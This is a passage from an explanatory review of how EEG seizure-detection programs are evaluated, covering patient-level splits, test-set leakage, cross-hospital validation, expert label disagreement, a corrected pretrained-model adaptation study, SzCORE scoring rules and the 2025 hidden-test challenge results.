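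Leaving out difficult patients can also raise a score, even if the split is correct. Kartali and colleagues found that their program did worst on CHB-MIT cases 6, 12, 14 and 24, and that some earlier studies had excluded all four. They also took the published code from a 2025 study by Kashefi and colleagues and ran it on unseen patients. It found only 24 per cent of the seizure segments, although 99 per cent of its detections were correct.

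### Unseen patients in the Boston recordings

In *Epileptic seizure detection using CHB-MIT dataset*, Ali, Angelova and Karmakar split the data by patient and used nearly all the recordings. They left out 31 of the 686 files because these had different channels, which removed 23 of the 198 seizures. Their program cuts the EEG into five-second segments and classifies them with a random forest. They trained it on equal amounts of seizure and seizure-free EEG but tested it on all the remaining files of the held-out patients, in which seizure-free segments outnumber seizure segments by 344 to 1.

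When Ali and colleagues divided the patients into five groups and held out one group at a time, the average sensitivity was 73 per cent. It rose to 75 per cent when they held out one patient at a time, perhaps because the program trained on more patients. In both tests, the program raised about five false alarms per hour, or well over 100 a day.

These sensitivities are averages over patients, so a patient with 2 seizures counts as much as one with 27. When the program trained on all but one patient, it found 103 of the 175 seizures, or 59 per cent. It found every seizure in 11 of the 24 cases, but only 1 of 27 in case 12 and none of 20 in case 15. Excluding these two cases from the count would raise the share to 80 per cent.

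Information about the test patients still leaked into the program's development in two small ways. Ali and colleagues chose 34 of 92 features per channel using labelled data from five patients who were later included in the test. They also counted the girl with two sets of recordings as two people, cases 1 and 21, so the program trained on one set when they tested it on the other. This overlap does not seem to have helped much, since the program found only two of the four seizures in case 21.

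Kartali and colleagues trained a small neural network on one-second windows and tested it on patients outside the training set. They averaged its outputs over ten seconds, discarded detections shorter than ten seconds and merged those less than 90 seconds apart. One set of thresholds gave an average sensitivity of 72 per cent and 0.62 false alarms per hour. Thresholds chosen to find more seizures raised these to 78 per cent and 1.59.

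The network had not trained on the test patients, but Kartali and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each one using the errors on that patient's own recordings. The thresholds in the first set ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Nobody could choose a threshold this way for a new patient, whose seizures have no labels yet. Even for a patient with some labelled seizures, the results are too favourable, because the same recordings were used to set the threshold and measure the result. A fairer test would set the threshold on the first days of recording and measure performance on later ones.

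The averages also leave out case 6, because Kartali and colleagues considered nearly all of this patient's seizures too short for a program that ignores detections under ten seconds. Ali and colleagues' program found nine of the patient's ten seizures, but raised about 14 false alarms per hour.

| Study | Did the program train on the test patient? | Sensitivity | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
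| Shoeb and Guttag | yes, on other records | 96% of all seizures | 2 for the median patient |
| Ali and colleagues | no | 75% on average, 59% of all seizures | 115 on average |
| Kartali and colleagues, fewer alarms | no, but it set the threshold | 72% on average | 15 on average |
| Kartali and colleagues, more seizures found | no, but it set the threshold | 78% on average | 38 on average |

The rows differ in scoring as well as in the split. Ali and colleagues count a seizure as found only if the program marks at least 70 per cent of its duration. Kartali and colleagues count it if a detection overlaps any part of the seizure, the 30 seconds before it or the minute after it. Their higher sensitivity therefore does not show that their network is better. The false-alarm averages also depend heavily on a few patients. When Ali and colleagues held out one patient at a time, the median patient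 had about 73 false alarms per day, still far above Shoeb and Guttag's 2.

A patient-level split also does not make a score on balanced samples comparable with one on complete recordings. Kartali and colleagues report a precision of 88 per cent for their windows and 3 per cent for the segments of Ali and colleagues, and present this as a significant improvement. But their own figure comes from equal numbers of seizure and seizure-free windows. With a sensitivity of 74 per cent, it implies that the network wrongly flags about 10 per cent of the seizure-free windows. If these were 344 times as common as seizure windows, precision would be

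0.74/(0.74 + 344 × 0.104) ≈ 2 per cent.

The two programs therefore have similar precision before any smoothing or merging.

### How strongly errors cluster by patient

The results of Ali and colleagues for individual patients also make it possible to estimate the correlation r between results from the same patient, which the Bonn files cannot supply. A standard estimate compares the variation between patients, B, with the variation within patients, W:

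r = (B − W)/(B + (k − 1)W),

where k is the average number of seizures per patient, adjusted for unequal numbers. For the test that held out one patient at a time, B is 1.27, W is 0.086 and k is 7.1, which gives an r of about 0.66. If this value applied to Bonn and each patient had supplied 20 seizure segments, the 100 segments would be worth about 7 independent ones. The lower bound on sensitivity after a perfect score would be about 67 per cent.

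This estimate is only a rough guide. It falls to about 0.3 without cases 12 and 15, which would put the Bonn bound at about 82 per cent. It also comes from a detector that missed many seizures, and it concerns whole seizures rather than segments. Still, with or without those cases, the estimate is well above the 0.1 that would leave the Bonn bound at 92 per cent.

### Matching the split to the use

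In 2017, two groups debated in *GigaScience* how to split medical data. Saeb and colleagues argued that the test should match the intended use, so a program meant for new people needs to be tested on new people. They had found the same kind of leak in movement recordings from smartphones, as Brookshire and colleagues mention. Little and colleagues replied that testing on held-out subjects can also give misleading results.

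Holding out patients underestimates the performance of a detector that will learn from each patient's earlier seizures. It can also underestimate the performance of a general detector if the dataset is small. If only one patient has a certain type of seizure, holding out that patient removes every example of it from the training data, whereas a larger dataset would contain others.

Testing a program on people it wasn't trained on also does not remove differences that affect everyone in a group. Even if the Bonn files identified the patients, a program tested this way could still separate set A from set E by the type of electrode.

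These objections are reasons to choose the split carefully, but they do not justify splitting segments at random to estimate performance in new patients. The right split depends on what will be new to the detector in use.

| Intended use | What will be new | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| an alarm for a patient with labelled seizures | later seizures of the same patient | the later part of each patient's recordings, with seizures kept whole |
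| a general detector adjusted to each patient | a person, and then that person's later seizures | whole patients, except for the early seizures used for the adjustment |
| a general detector without adjustment | a person | whole patients |
| a detector for another hospital | people, equipment and staff | all recordings from one hospital |

The second use is a compromise between general and patient-specific detectors. Shafiezadeh and colleagues report that adjusting the program to the new patient improved the results in all 11 prediction studies that tried it. In their own work, one or two seizures were enough for some improvement. Other teams used all but one of the patient's seizures, which would mean a long wait before the program was ready.

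A random split of the one-second Bonn rows does not match any of these uses. It tests whether a program can label one second of EEG when someone has already labelled most of the other 22 seconds of the same segment.

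## 2021 onwards: Testing detectors on recordings from other hospitals

A test on new patients can still overstate a detector's accuracy if all the recordings come from one hospital. The hospital records the training and test patients with the same kind of amplifier, its technicians place the electrodes in the same way, and the same people decide what counts as a seizure. External validation removes these similarities by testing the detector on recordings from a source not used to develop it.

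In machine learning, domain shift is a difference between the data used to train a program and the data it later processes. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats each person as a separate domain, because skull thickness, brain anatomy and resting rhythms give each person's EEG a recognisable signature. It cites an experiment in which a neural network identified which of 40 people a recording came from with up to 63 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. A change of hospital adds further differences to those between people.

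Some differences between hospitals' recordings are easy to correct. Each cycle of a 10 Hz wave spans about 17 readings at the Bonn sampling rate and about 26 at the CHB-MIT rate of 256 per second. A network trained on Bonn would therefore process the CHB-MIT wave as if it were about 7 Hz, unless someone first converted both recordings to the same rate. The number of electrodes is a bigger problem. *Multi-center Assessment of CNN-Transformer with Belief Matching Loss* (Peh, Thangavel and colleagues, 2022) compared six public collections with between 16 and 216 channels per recording, and many networks accept only the number they were trained on.

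The patients differ too. In *Deep Learning for Generalized EEG Seizure Detection after Hypoxia–Ischemia*, a study of fetal sheep, Abbasi, Davidson and colleagues (2024) point out that brain maturity and treatments such as cooling change the shape of newborns' seizures. The young people in CHB-MIT had stopped their medication for the recording, whereas doctors often sedate patients in intensive care. Artifacts also depend on the setting, since a child eating disturbs the EEG differently from a ventilator.

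### When experts disagree about the labels

Hospitals also differ in who labels the seizures. Three experts, each with over ten years' experience, independently marked the seizures in the Helsinki recordings of 79 newborns. They marked 402, 429 and 548 seizures, according to *A deep learning framework for epileptic seizure detection based on neonatal EEG*. All three found seizures in 40 of the babies and none did in 22, but they disagreed about whether the other 17 had seizures.

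A program that exactly reproduced the shortest expert's list, which has 402 seizures, would have a sensitivity of 100 per cent against that list. Its sensitivity against the longest list, which has 548, would be at most 73 per cent if each detection can match only one seizure. These counts may exaggerate the disagreement between the experts, because one may mark a single long seizure where another marks two short ones.

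Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, asked five to seven experts to read 604 recordings from adults in three American hospital systems. The experts looked for status epilepticus, which in the EEG means seizure activity that lasts at least 10 minutes or adds up to at least a fifth of an hour. A common way to settle such labels is a majority vote among three experts. Depending on which three voted, between 4 and 18 of the recordings were labelled as status epilepticus. Individual experts found between 12.5 and 100 per cent of the cases recognised by a majority of the whole group.

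These readers had a harder task than usual because they saw only eight channels from a headband and had no information about the patient. Several of the researchers work for the headband's maker, which also sells a detection program and may benefit from evidence that experts are inconsistent. But the results fit those from Helsinki, where the experts had full recordings.

Other studies report much better agreement. In *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists*, Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues (2021) compared the two groups' readings of 1,528 recordings of 20 minutes each and found 97 per cent agreement about seizures and status epilepticus. When seizures are rare, however, most such agreement is about recordings that contain none. In the headband study, at least four fifths of the readers agreed on 582 of the 604 recordings (96 per cent),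 but only two of those 582 showed status epilepticus. Alsherbini and colleagues also cite a chance-corrected agreement of 0.34 for seizures in large datasets, on a scale where guessing would score 0 and perfect agreement 1.

Programs can also be compared with experts. In *Seizure Detection* (2021), Scheuer, Wilson and Antony had three experts and two programs mark the seizures in 120 long recordings from epilepsy monitoring units, then scored each expert against the other two and each program against each expert. Agreement among the experts was "modest". The better program had a sensitivity of 78 per cent, with one false alarm per day, and was statistically no worse than the experts by the study's criteria. Scheuer and Wilson work for the company that makes it. On ordinary long recordings, a sensitivity of 78 per cent may be close to what one expert would score against another.

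If a program agrees with one reader 99 per cent of the time, and a colleague would agree with that reader 97 per cent of the time, the program may have learned the reader's habits. This would not help at a hospital with different readers. The recordings may also contain few doubtful cases. This is likely for the Bonn recordings, because the researchers chose clean segments from channels in which the seizure was visible.

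### From Temple to five other collections

Peh and colleagues trained a detector on the Temple recordings and tested it on five other collections without retraining. The detector handles different electrode layouts by first rating each channel separately with a neural network. It then summarises the ratings in 40 numbers, regardless of the number of channels, and a second classifier uses these to label the segment as seizure or non-seizure. Finally, the detector applies the usual smoothing and merging.

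They tried windows of 3, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. The table gives the results for 20 seconds because classification of the Temple segments was best at that length, so a developer with only those data would have chosen it. The Temple row comes from cross-validation. SWEC-ETHZ is a Swiss collection, and EIM and IEEGP combine recordings from several centres.

| Recordings | Subjects | Hours | Seizures | Seizures found | False alarms per hour |
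|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple: adults, scalp | 637 | 922 | 3,050 | 66% | 1.0 |
| CHB-MIT: children, scalp | 24 | 980 | 185 | 77% | 0.4 |
| Helsinki: newborns, scalp | 75 | 114 | 517 | 25% | 0.4 |
| SWEC-ETHZ: adults, inside the skull | 16 | 14 | 100 | 85% | 3.0 |
| EIM: adults, inside the skull | 31 | 8 | 102 | 95% | – |
| IEEGP: people and dogs, inside the skull | 12 | 7 | 12 | 45% | 0.5 |

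The dash replaces a rate of 0.5 false alarms per hour, which contradicts the precision of 100 per cent reported for the same test.

The detector worked well on the Boston dataset, finding 77 per cent of the seizures with about 11 false alarms per day, although it had never trained on a recording from that hospital. Ali and colleagues' program, which had trained on other patients from the same dataset, found 75 per cent on average with 115 false alarms per day. Their stricter scoring rule explains some of this difference, but a detector from another hospital can evidently compete with one developed locally.

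The detector did much worse on newborns, whose seizures look very different from those of adults. Using three-second windows doubled the share of seizures found to 52 per cent but raised false alarms to 2.9 per hour. A hospital would have to choose the window length before knowing which worked best on its own patients.

The high scores on recordings from inside the skull need more caution, because every file in those three collections contains a seizure and most files are short. With three-second windows, the detector had 100 per cent sensitivity and precision on EIM, but before smoothing it had labelled 99 per cent of the seizure-free segments as seizures. The scoring rule counts a detection as correct if its overlap with a seizure covers at least 30 per cent of both. The reported accuracy implies that about 63 per cent of the EIM segments come from seizures, so a program that marked each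 whole file as a seizure would also score close to 100 per cent.

The Swiss recordings provide better evidence that a detector trained on scalp EEG can work on recordings from inside the skull. With 20-second windows, it correctly labelled 86 per cent of the seizure segments and 87 per cent of the non-seizure segments, compared with 80 and 90 per cent on the Temple recordings.

Scores on different collections also differ because some recordings are easier than others. To isolate the effect of the training data, researchers need to test two versions of a program on the same recordings. Peh and colleagues did this on the Boston recordings, comparing a version trained on that collection, CHB-MIT, with one trained on Temple. According to their results table, the Boston-trained version found 57 per cent of the seizures with about one false alarm per day, while the Temple-trained version found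 77 per cent with 11 false alarms per day. They conclude that Temple is the better training source because it contains many more seizures. But their text gives different figures for the Boston-trained version, and the figures in the table could simply reflect a different balance between missed seizures and false alarms.

They also describe an earlier experiment by Saab and colleagues, who trained one version of a program at Temple and another at Stanford University, then compared their AUCs. The AUC is the probability that a random seizure segment gets a higher score than a random seizure-free one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. On the Stanford recordings, the Stanford version had an AUC of 94 per cent and the Temple version 70 per cent. On the Temple recordings, the two were much closer, at 74 per cent for the Stanford version and 78 per cent for the Temple version. Training and testing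 only at Stanford would not have shown that a program trained elsewhere could do so much worse there.

Two designs that score similarly on recordings from the training hospital can also differ greatly on recordings from another. Peh and colleagues compared a simpler version of their network that reads each channel separately with one that reads 20 channels together. With five-second windows, the single-channel version detected 70 per cent of the Temple seizures and the 20-channel version detected 67 per cent. On CHB-MIT, which has the same 20 channels, the single-channel version still detected 57 per cent, but the 20-channel version detected only 8 per cent. With other window lengths, the 20-channel version detected between 37 and 52 per cent.

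Labelling habits can change a detector's score even if the detector and the patients stay the same. With 20-second windows, the main detector found 70 per cent of the Temple seizures longer than 10 seconds but 33 per cent of the shorter ones. If readers at one hospital marked only the longer seizures, the detector's sensitivity there would be about 70 per cent. If readers at another hospital also marked the shorter ones, and these made up half of the marked seizures, its sensitivity would be about 52 per cent.

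### From mice to the Bonn patients

The best mouse-trained network of Darankoum and colleagues also did well on data from elsewhere. Its F1 score was slightly higher on all five Bonn sets than on the 17 mice kept for testing. Seizures made up a similar share of both datasets, 17 per cent for the mice and 20 per cent for Bonn, so the proportion of seizures does not explain why the network did better on human recordings.

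Both sources include electrodes in the hippocampus and subjects with the same kind of epilepsy, which probably helped. But a network should normally do better on new animals from its own laboratory than on people recorded in another country decades earlier. The simplest explanation is that the Bonn segments are easier to classify.

The team's simpler network, like its best one, did much worse when it had to mark whole seizures in continuous mouse recordings. Its F1 score was 0.496 at best, and zero when its four-second window moved in steps of two seconds. This is partly due to the strict scoring rule, which requires boundaries to be placed within one second, and that is difficult with such large steps. The Bonn files contain no boundaries, so the successful transfer from mice to people was shown only on the easier task.

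### Adapting a pretrained model to a new hospital

Labels from a new hospital are expensive, but unlabelled recordings are plentiful. Some researchers therefore start with a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned general patterns from unlabelled EEG. CBraMod learned by reconstructing hidden parts of the signal, while BIOT learned to recognise altered versions of the same segment as related, a method called contrastive learning.

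The main part of such a model is its encoder, which turns each window of EEG into a list of numbers. To test how useful these numbers are, researchers leave the encoder unchanged and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe recognises seizures well, the encoder's numbers already largely separate seizures from other EEG.

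In *Parameter-Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation for EEG-FM under Fixed Computational Budgets*, Dani and Liebe (2026) added a step before the probe, continuing the original training on unlabelled windows from the new source but changing only the encoder's last layer. They reported that this raised the AUC on CHB-MIT by 36 percentage points for BIOT and 30 for CBraMod. Neither model had been pretrained on recordings from Boston, so this looked like a way to adapt a model to a new hospital with little computation.

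*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, November 2026) examined the released code, repeated the comparison, and found that its two sides started from different encoders. The probe without adaptation used the pretrained weights, but the adaptation step started from random weights unless the user added a setting that was missing from all the supplied configuration files.

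A second problem with CBraMod was that the probe used the output of the layer that reconstructs the signal instead of the encoder's output. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, also stayed active while the probe was learning.

Johny and Sankoorikal then used the pretrained weights on both sides, read the encoder's output directly and switched dropout off.

| Model and comparison | AUC without adaptation | AUC with adaptation | Difference in points |
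|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT, as first reported | 46.9% | 83.1% | +36.2 |
| BIOT, matched | 55.0% | 54.4% | −0.6 |
| CBraMod, as first reported | 54.1% | 83.7% | +29.5 |
| CBraMod, matched | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.0 |

The 95 per cent interval for the matched BIOT difference runs from −3.8 to +2.6 points, and the interval for CBraMod is within 0.04 points of zero. These intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same test patients. CBraMod without adaptation also did better than the original study's adapted version, so the main problem in that study was a weak baseline. Johny and Sankoorikal could not verify which settings had produced the four published figures, and none of the configurations they tried reproduced them all.

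BIOT reached an AUC of about 90 per cent with random weights, compared with 55 per cent with its pretrained weights. The choice of test patients largely explains this result. The split kept training and test patients separate, but the test set contained only cases 23 and 24. The pretrained encoder scored 41 per cent on one case, where the random encoder scored 97, and 64 per cent on the other, where the random encoder scored 86. When the researchers tested on five groups of patients in turn, the random encoder's average advantage with adaptation fell from 36 points to 0.2, with an interval from −17 to +17.

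The test set also mislabeled windows in the middle of long seizures as seizure-free, because a ten-second window counted as a seizure only if a seizure started or ended inside it. This affected 70 of the 114 regular test windows that contained seizure activity. Extra overlapping windows made up 206 of the 252 seizure examples in the test set. At least 14 papers use this procedure, which comes from the code for BIOT. Correcting the labels changed the task from finding the edges of seizures to finding seizures, but the random encoder kept its advantage on the two patients.

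Johny and Sankoorikal used the small Siena dataset to check whether their result was specific to CHB-MIT. On Siena, adapting BIOT's encoder to EEG gave an average gain of 9.2 points, but adapting it to random noise gave 7.6, so most of the gain did not depend on learning anything about the new patients.

The probe had also received too little training. When the researchers tried 30 settings and allowed up to 500 passes through the data, BIOT's AUC on Siena without adaptation rose from 51 to 74 per cent. The gain from adaptation shrank to 1.7 points, with an interval from −1.0 to +4.4 when corrected for overlap between training groups. For CBraMod, adaptation had made almost no difference on Siena even before this tuning.

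Across 18 related comparisons with well-trained probes, the average effect of adaptation ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. Twelve comparisons were precise enough to rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction. The other six do not rule out a larger effect, but none shows a gain clearly above zero after the correction. The study covers only two models and one adaptation method, so other methods may still help. Pretraining may also be useful. CBraMod's pretrained encoder scored 5.5 points higher on average than a random one across the five groups of Boston patients, although that advantage is also uncertain after the correction.

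## 2024 to 2026: Common scoring rules and a hidden test set

Differences in data, splits and scoring make most published results impossible to compare. Dan gives three examples in *Towards a unified framework for the validation of EEG-based seizure detection algorithms*. One detector had an F1 score of 77 per cent on CHB-MIT, scored by segment. Another had an F1 score of 99 per cent on part of the Temple corpus, which its developers split at random although they wanted a detector for new patients. The third was trained on one collection and tested on another, and had a sensitivity of 62 per cent when whole seizures were counted. The third detector may be the best despite having the lowest figure, because its test was the most demanding.

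In 2024, Dan and other engineers and neurologists published SzCORE (Seizure Community Open-source Research Evaluation), a common procedure for evaluating seizure detectors. They used it in a 2025 challenge that tested detectors on recordings no competitor had seen.

### A common format

Public scalp EEG datasets have 17 to 128 channels, sampled at 250 to 1,000 Hz. SzCORE converts them all to 19 standard electrodes in a fixed order, each measured against the average of the 19 and sampled at 256 Hz. A detector returns a text file with the start and duration of every seizure it finds. The experts' labels use the same format, so one scoring program can compare any detector with any expert. EPFL's guide to SzCORE also requires a patient-level split for general detectors, while patient-specific detectors must train only on recordings made before the test recordings.

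CHB-MIT does not fit this format because its channels store voltage differences between neighbouring electrodes. These differences can be calculated from the 19 separate voltages, but not the other way round. If the voltage at every electrode in a chain rose by 10 microvolts, the differences between them would stay the same. *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) proves that the usual 18 differences contain only 16 independent values, too few to recover 19 voltages.

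SzCORE reports sensitivity, precision, F1 score and false alarms per day, but deliberately leaves out accuracy and specificity. Specificity has no clear meaning when the unit is a whole seizure, because nobody can count the seizures that did not happen. If each second is scored separately, accuracy and specificity are both close to 100 per cent for almost any program that rarely raises an alarm.

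### The same output scored in two ways

SzCORE can score a detector second by second or event by event. For event-based scoring, it applies these rules:

| Rule | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | any overlap counts as a detection, however short | to favour sensitivity |
| Tolerance | 30 seconds before a seizure and 60 seconds after it | experts disagree about exact boundaries, and a slightly early or long mark does little harm |
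| Merging | events less than 90 seconds apart become one | seizures seldom follow each other so quickly |
| Splitting | events longer than 5 minutes become several | such long seizures are exceptional |

A hypothetical one-hour recording shows how much the choice matters. It contains two seizures, lasting 60 and 40 seconds, and the detector marks four short stretches.

| Experts' label | Detector's marks | Score by second | Score by event |
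|---|---|---|---|
| seizure, 10:00–11:00 | 10:50–11:20 | 10 s right, 50 s missed, 20 s false | found |
| seizure, 30:00–30:40 | 31:10–31:20 | 40 s missed, 10 s false | found, thanks to the tolerance |
| no seizure | 45:00–45:05 and 46:00–46:05 | 10 s false | one false alarm after merging |

Scored second by second, the detector correctly marks 10 of the 100 seizure seconds and wrongly marks 40 other seconds as seizure. Its sensitivity is 10 per cent, its precision 20 per cent and its F1 score 0.13. Scored by event, it finds both seizures and raises one false alarm, so its sensitivity is 100 per cent, its precision 67 per cent and its F1 score 0.80.

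The score by event can also be lower than the score by second. A program that marks both seizures exactly, but also wrongly marks three isolated two-second bursts, has an F1 score of 0.97 by second and 0.57 by event.

Real detectors show similar differences between scores by event and by second. In EPFL's 2023 results, a random forest trained on CHB-MIT had an F1 score of 0.55 by event and 0.29 by second. Mohammadi and Zarei tested SeizureTransformer, which had won the 2025 challenge, on Temple patients outside its training data. Its F1 score was 0.62 by event and 0.46 by second.

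*Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* (2017) calls overlap rules "very permissive" and proposes time-aligned scoring, which gives partial credit for the share of each seizure that the detector marks. In the example, the detector would score 10/60 for the longer seizure and nothing for the other, so its sensitivity would be 8 per cent instead of 100.

The tolerance also helps programs that raise many alarms, because it turns a one-minute seizure into a target of two and a half minutes. If a program raises 1.34 alarms per day at random times, the chance that one hits this target is about 0.2 per cent. With 290 random alarms per day, the chance is about 40 per cent.

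### Three published detectors, rebuilt

*Benchmark of EEG-based seizure detection algorithms with SzCORE* applied these rules to existing work. The researchers found 19 papers on general detectors trained on public datasets, rebuilt three of the detectors and tested them in the SzCORE framework. All three had a sensitivity above 90 per cent, but their precision was only 10 to 40 per cent, or 1.5 to 9 false alarms for every correct one. At a sensitivity of 90 per cent, that precision would give an F1 score between 0.18 and 0.55.

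The results differed considerably from those in the original papers. They also varied between datasets, which the researchers link to how often seizures occur in each. Three of 19 detectors is a small sample, and a rebuilt program can perform worse than the original if the paper leaves out a detail. The challenge avoided the rebuilding problem because developers submitted their own finished programs.

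### The 2025 challenge

*SzCORE as a benchmark* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) first reported the results of the challenge. The final version, *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026.

The test recordings came from the Filadelfia epilepsy centre in Dianalund, Denmark. They cover 65 patients, 4,360 hours and 398 seizures. The patients were aged 5 to 66, and eight were children. Each had at least one seizure visible on both video and EEG. Three certified specialists marked the seizures independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

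Competitors could train on any data they had, but they never received the Danish recordings. They sent in finished programs, which the organisers ran on isolated computers. Nineteen teams or individuals made 30 submissions, and 28 worked. Many were variants of one another, so the 30 submissions represent 20 distinct methods.

The winner, SeizureTransformer, is a neural network with 44 million parameters that estimates the probability of a seizure at every reading. Dan and colleagues report that, averaged over patients, it had an F1 score of 32 per cent, a sensitivity of 37 per cent, a precision of 29 per cent and 1.34 false alarms per day. If these averages also held for all the recordings together, it would have found about 147 of the 398 seizures and raised about 243 false alarms in 182 days.

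This sensitivity is low even for a detector that raises few false alarms. Scheuer and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 78 per cent, with one false alarm per day, for a commercial program on other recordings. Seizures that do not show in scalp EEG cannot explain the result, because the organisers chose patients whose seizures were visible in the EEG.

Another submission, STORM, found 99 per cent of the seizures but raised 290 false alarms per day. A program that marked every recording as one continuous seizure would score about the same, because SzCORE would split that seizure into 288 five-minute events per day, and nearly every real seizure would overlap with one. STORM may have produced its alarms differently, but its score is not evidence that it can recognise seizures.

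### Why the winning score fell from 43 to 32 per cent

The 2025 report gave the same winner an F1 score of 43 per cent and a precision of 45 per cent. Its sensitivity was 37 per cent in both versions. The differences in F1 score and precision probably come mostly from patients in whom a program marked nothing, which makes precision undefined. The 2025 results leave precision blank for a submission that never raised an alarm, whereas the final version counts it as zero.

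The ten open-source submissions that appear in both versions support this explanation. The table gives F1 scores and sensitivity in per cent. The developers' own scores come from data they chose, and a range means they reported several scores.

| Submission | Developers' own F1 | F1, 2025 report | F1, ICML 2026 | Sensitivity | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | – | 43 | 32 | 37 | 1 |
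| DeepSOZ-HEM | 68 | 31 | 30 | 58 | 14 |
| zhu-transformer | 11–51 | 20 | 19 | 46 | 24 |
| eventNet | 22–52 | 14 | 14 | 60 | 20 |
| SeizUnet | 61 | 19 | 11 | 16 | 4 |
| Channel-adaptive | 78 | 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Gradient Boost v2 | 72 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| DynaSD | – | 6 | 6 | 55 | 37 |
| SD2025 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 74 | 188 |
| eegwavenet | 2–31 | 2 | 2 | 92 | 237 |

Scores fell the most for the three programs with the fewest false alarms. Scores hardly changed for programs that raise many alarms, because they mark something in almost every patient. If the new rule explains the whole drop in SeizureTransformer's score, the program marked nothing in a quarter to just over a third of the patients.

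Counting these cases as zero is the better rule here because every patient had at least one seizure, so a program that marked nothing for a patient missed all of that patient's seizures. If the organisers ignored such patients, a program that found one seizure in one patient and marked nothing in the other 64 would have an average precision of 100 per cent, instead of the 1.5 per cent it gets when they count as zero.

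### Patients in whom the best programs failed

For 15 of the 65 patients, the top five submissions all had an F1 score of zero, meaning that none of them detected any of those patients' seizures. Only one seizure in the whole dataset was missed by all 28 submissions, but in these 15 patients only lower-ranked submissions detected seizures, and some of those raised alarms almost constantly.

Failures of this kind are easy to miss with as few patients as the Bonn dataset has. If 15 in 65 patients are this difficult, a random group of five would include no such patients 27 per cent of the time, since (50/65)^5 = 0.27.

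The programs agreed much less about false alarms. For 91 per cent of the false detections, fewer than a quarter of the programs made the same mistake. Dan and colleagues conclude that most false alarms come from each program's peculiarities rather than from artifacts that would trigger them all. A vote among several programs might therefore remove many false alarms, though it could not recover seizures that all the good programs miss.

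### Developers' scores and the hidden test

Nearly all the programs did worse in the challenge than their developers had reported, and a higher reported score did not indicate a better program. Developers had reported F1 scores above 70 per cent for six programs, but in the 2025 report the best version of each scored between 2 and 14 per cent. The best versions of DeepSOZ-HEM, S4Seizure, HySEIZa and Van Gogh Detect scored 26 to 36 per cent, although their developers had reported only 60 to 70 per cent.

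Zhu-transformer and eegwavenet, two of the three methods with wide ranges in the table, had challenge scores within those ranges. Their developers had reported results from more than one test, and the lower results better predicted performance on the hidden recordings.

The gap does not measure how much worse the programs became in a new hospital, because the developers used other data and sometimes other metrics. SeizureTransformer shows how misleading a direct comparison can be. On the Temple test patients, Mohammadi and Zarei measured an event-based F1 score of 62 per cent, almost twice its final score in Denmark:

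| | Temple | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures per day of recording | 64 | 2.2 |
| Sensitivity | 57% | 37% |
| False alarms per day | 16.7 | 1.34 |
| Precision | 69% | 29% |
| F1 score | 62% | 32% |

The program raised far fewer false alarms per day in Denmark, but its precision was lower because seizures were much rarer there. If it had kept its Temple sensitivity and false-alarm rate, its precision in Denmark would have been about 7 per cent and its F1 score about 12 per cent. The fall in F1 is therefore weak evidence that the program got worse.

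The fall in sensitivity from 57 to 37 per cent is more informative, because sensitivity does not depend on how rare seizures are. But the Temple figures pool all patients, while the Danish ones are averages over patients, and this choice can change a score considerably. EventNet's F1 score on the Siena recordings was 53 per cent when Dan and colleagues averaged over patients, and 46 per cent when Mohammadi and Zarei pooled the seizures.

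### One hospital and one ranking

All the test recordings came from one centre and one type of amplifier, so the scores might reflect something unusual about that hospital. To check, Dan and colleagues ran the open-source programs on other collections, without testing any program on a collection it had trained on. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

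| Collection | Type of recording | Programs compared | Correlation with the Danish ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeizeIT1 | continuous, from one hospital in Belgium | 13 | 0.82 |
| Siena | selected recordings | 14 | 0.73 |
| Temple | excerpts selected for seizures | 14 | 0.54 |

On SeizeIT1, 11 of the 13 programs stayed within two places of their Danish rank, and SeizureTransformer scored 36 per cent, close to its 32 per cent in Denmark, so the low scores are not limited to one hospital. But individual programs still varied, with SeizUnet scoring 32 per cent in Belgium and 11 per cent in Denmark. The Temple result shows that a ranking on selected excerpts poorly predicts the ranking on continuous recordings, even when the dataset is large.

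The choice of F1 as the main measure had more influence on who won. When seizures are rare, extra alarms lower F1 quickly. S4Seizure was submitted in three versions, each with a different threshold. One found 30 per cent of the seizures with 2 false alarms per day and had an F1 score of 34 per cent. Another found 56 per cent with 13 false alarms per day, but its F1 score was 24 per cent. A specialist who wants help reviewing a recording might well prefer the second version.

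Earlier contests made different choices. A 2014 contest used recordings from inside the skull, and one in 2023 used wearable EEG. The Neureka challenge in 2020 ranked programs with an explicit price for false alarms, which Moutonnet and colleagues give as

score = sensitivity − 2.5 × false alarms per day − 7.5 × channels used/19.

The score was sensitivity in percentage points minus 2.5 points for each false alarm per day, and a program that needed all 19 channels lost another 7.5 points. Under this rule, SeizureTransformer would still have narrowly won in 2025, with 37 − 2.5 × 1.34 = 33.7 points before the deduction for channels. If the deduction were only one point for each false alarm per day, it would have scored 35.7 and lost to a version of HySEIZa that found 60 per cent of the seizures with 13 false alarms per day, which would have scored 47.

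That version of HySEIZa also did best when Dan and colleagues ranked the submissions separately for each patient. Its average rank was 9.3 out of 28, while SeizureTransformer came ninth with an average of 12.0. The difference was not statistically significant, so which detector is best depends largely on the measure. But none of these results is near-perfect by any reasonable measure. Every submission that found at least 90 per cent of the seizures raised more than 230 false alarms per day.

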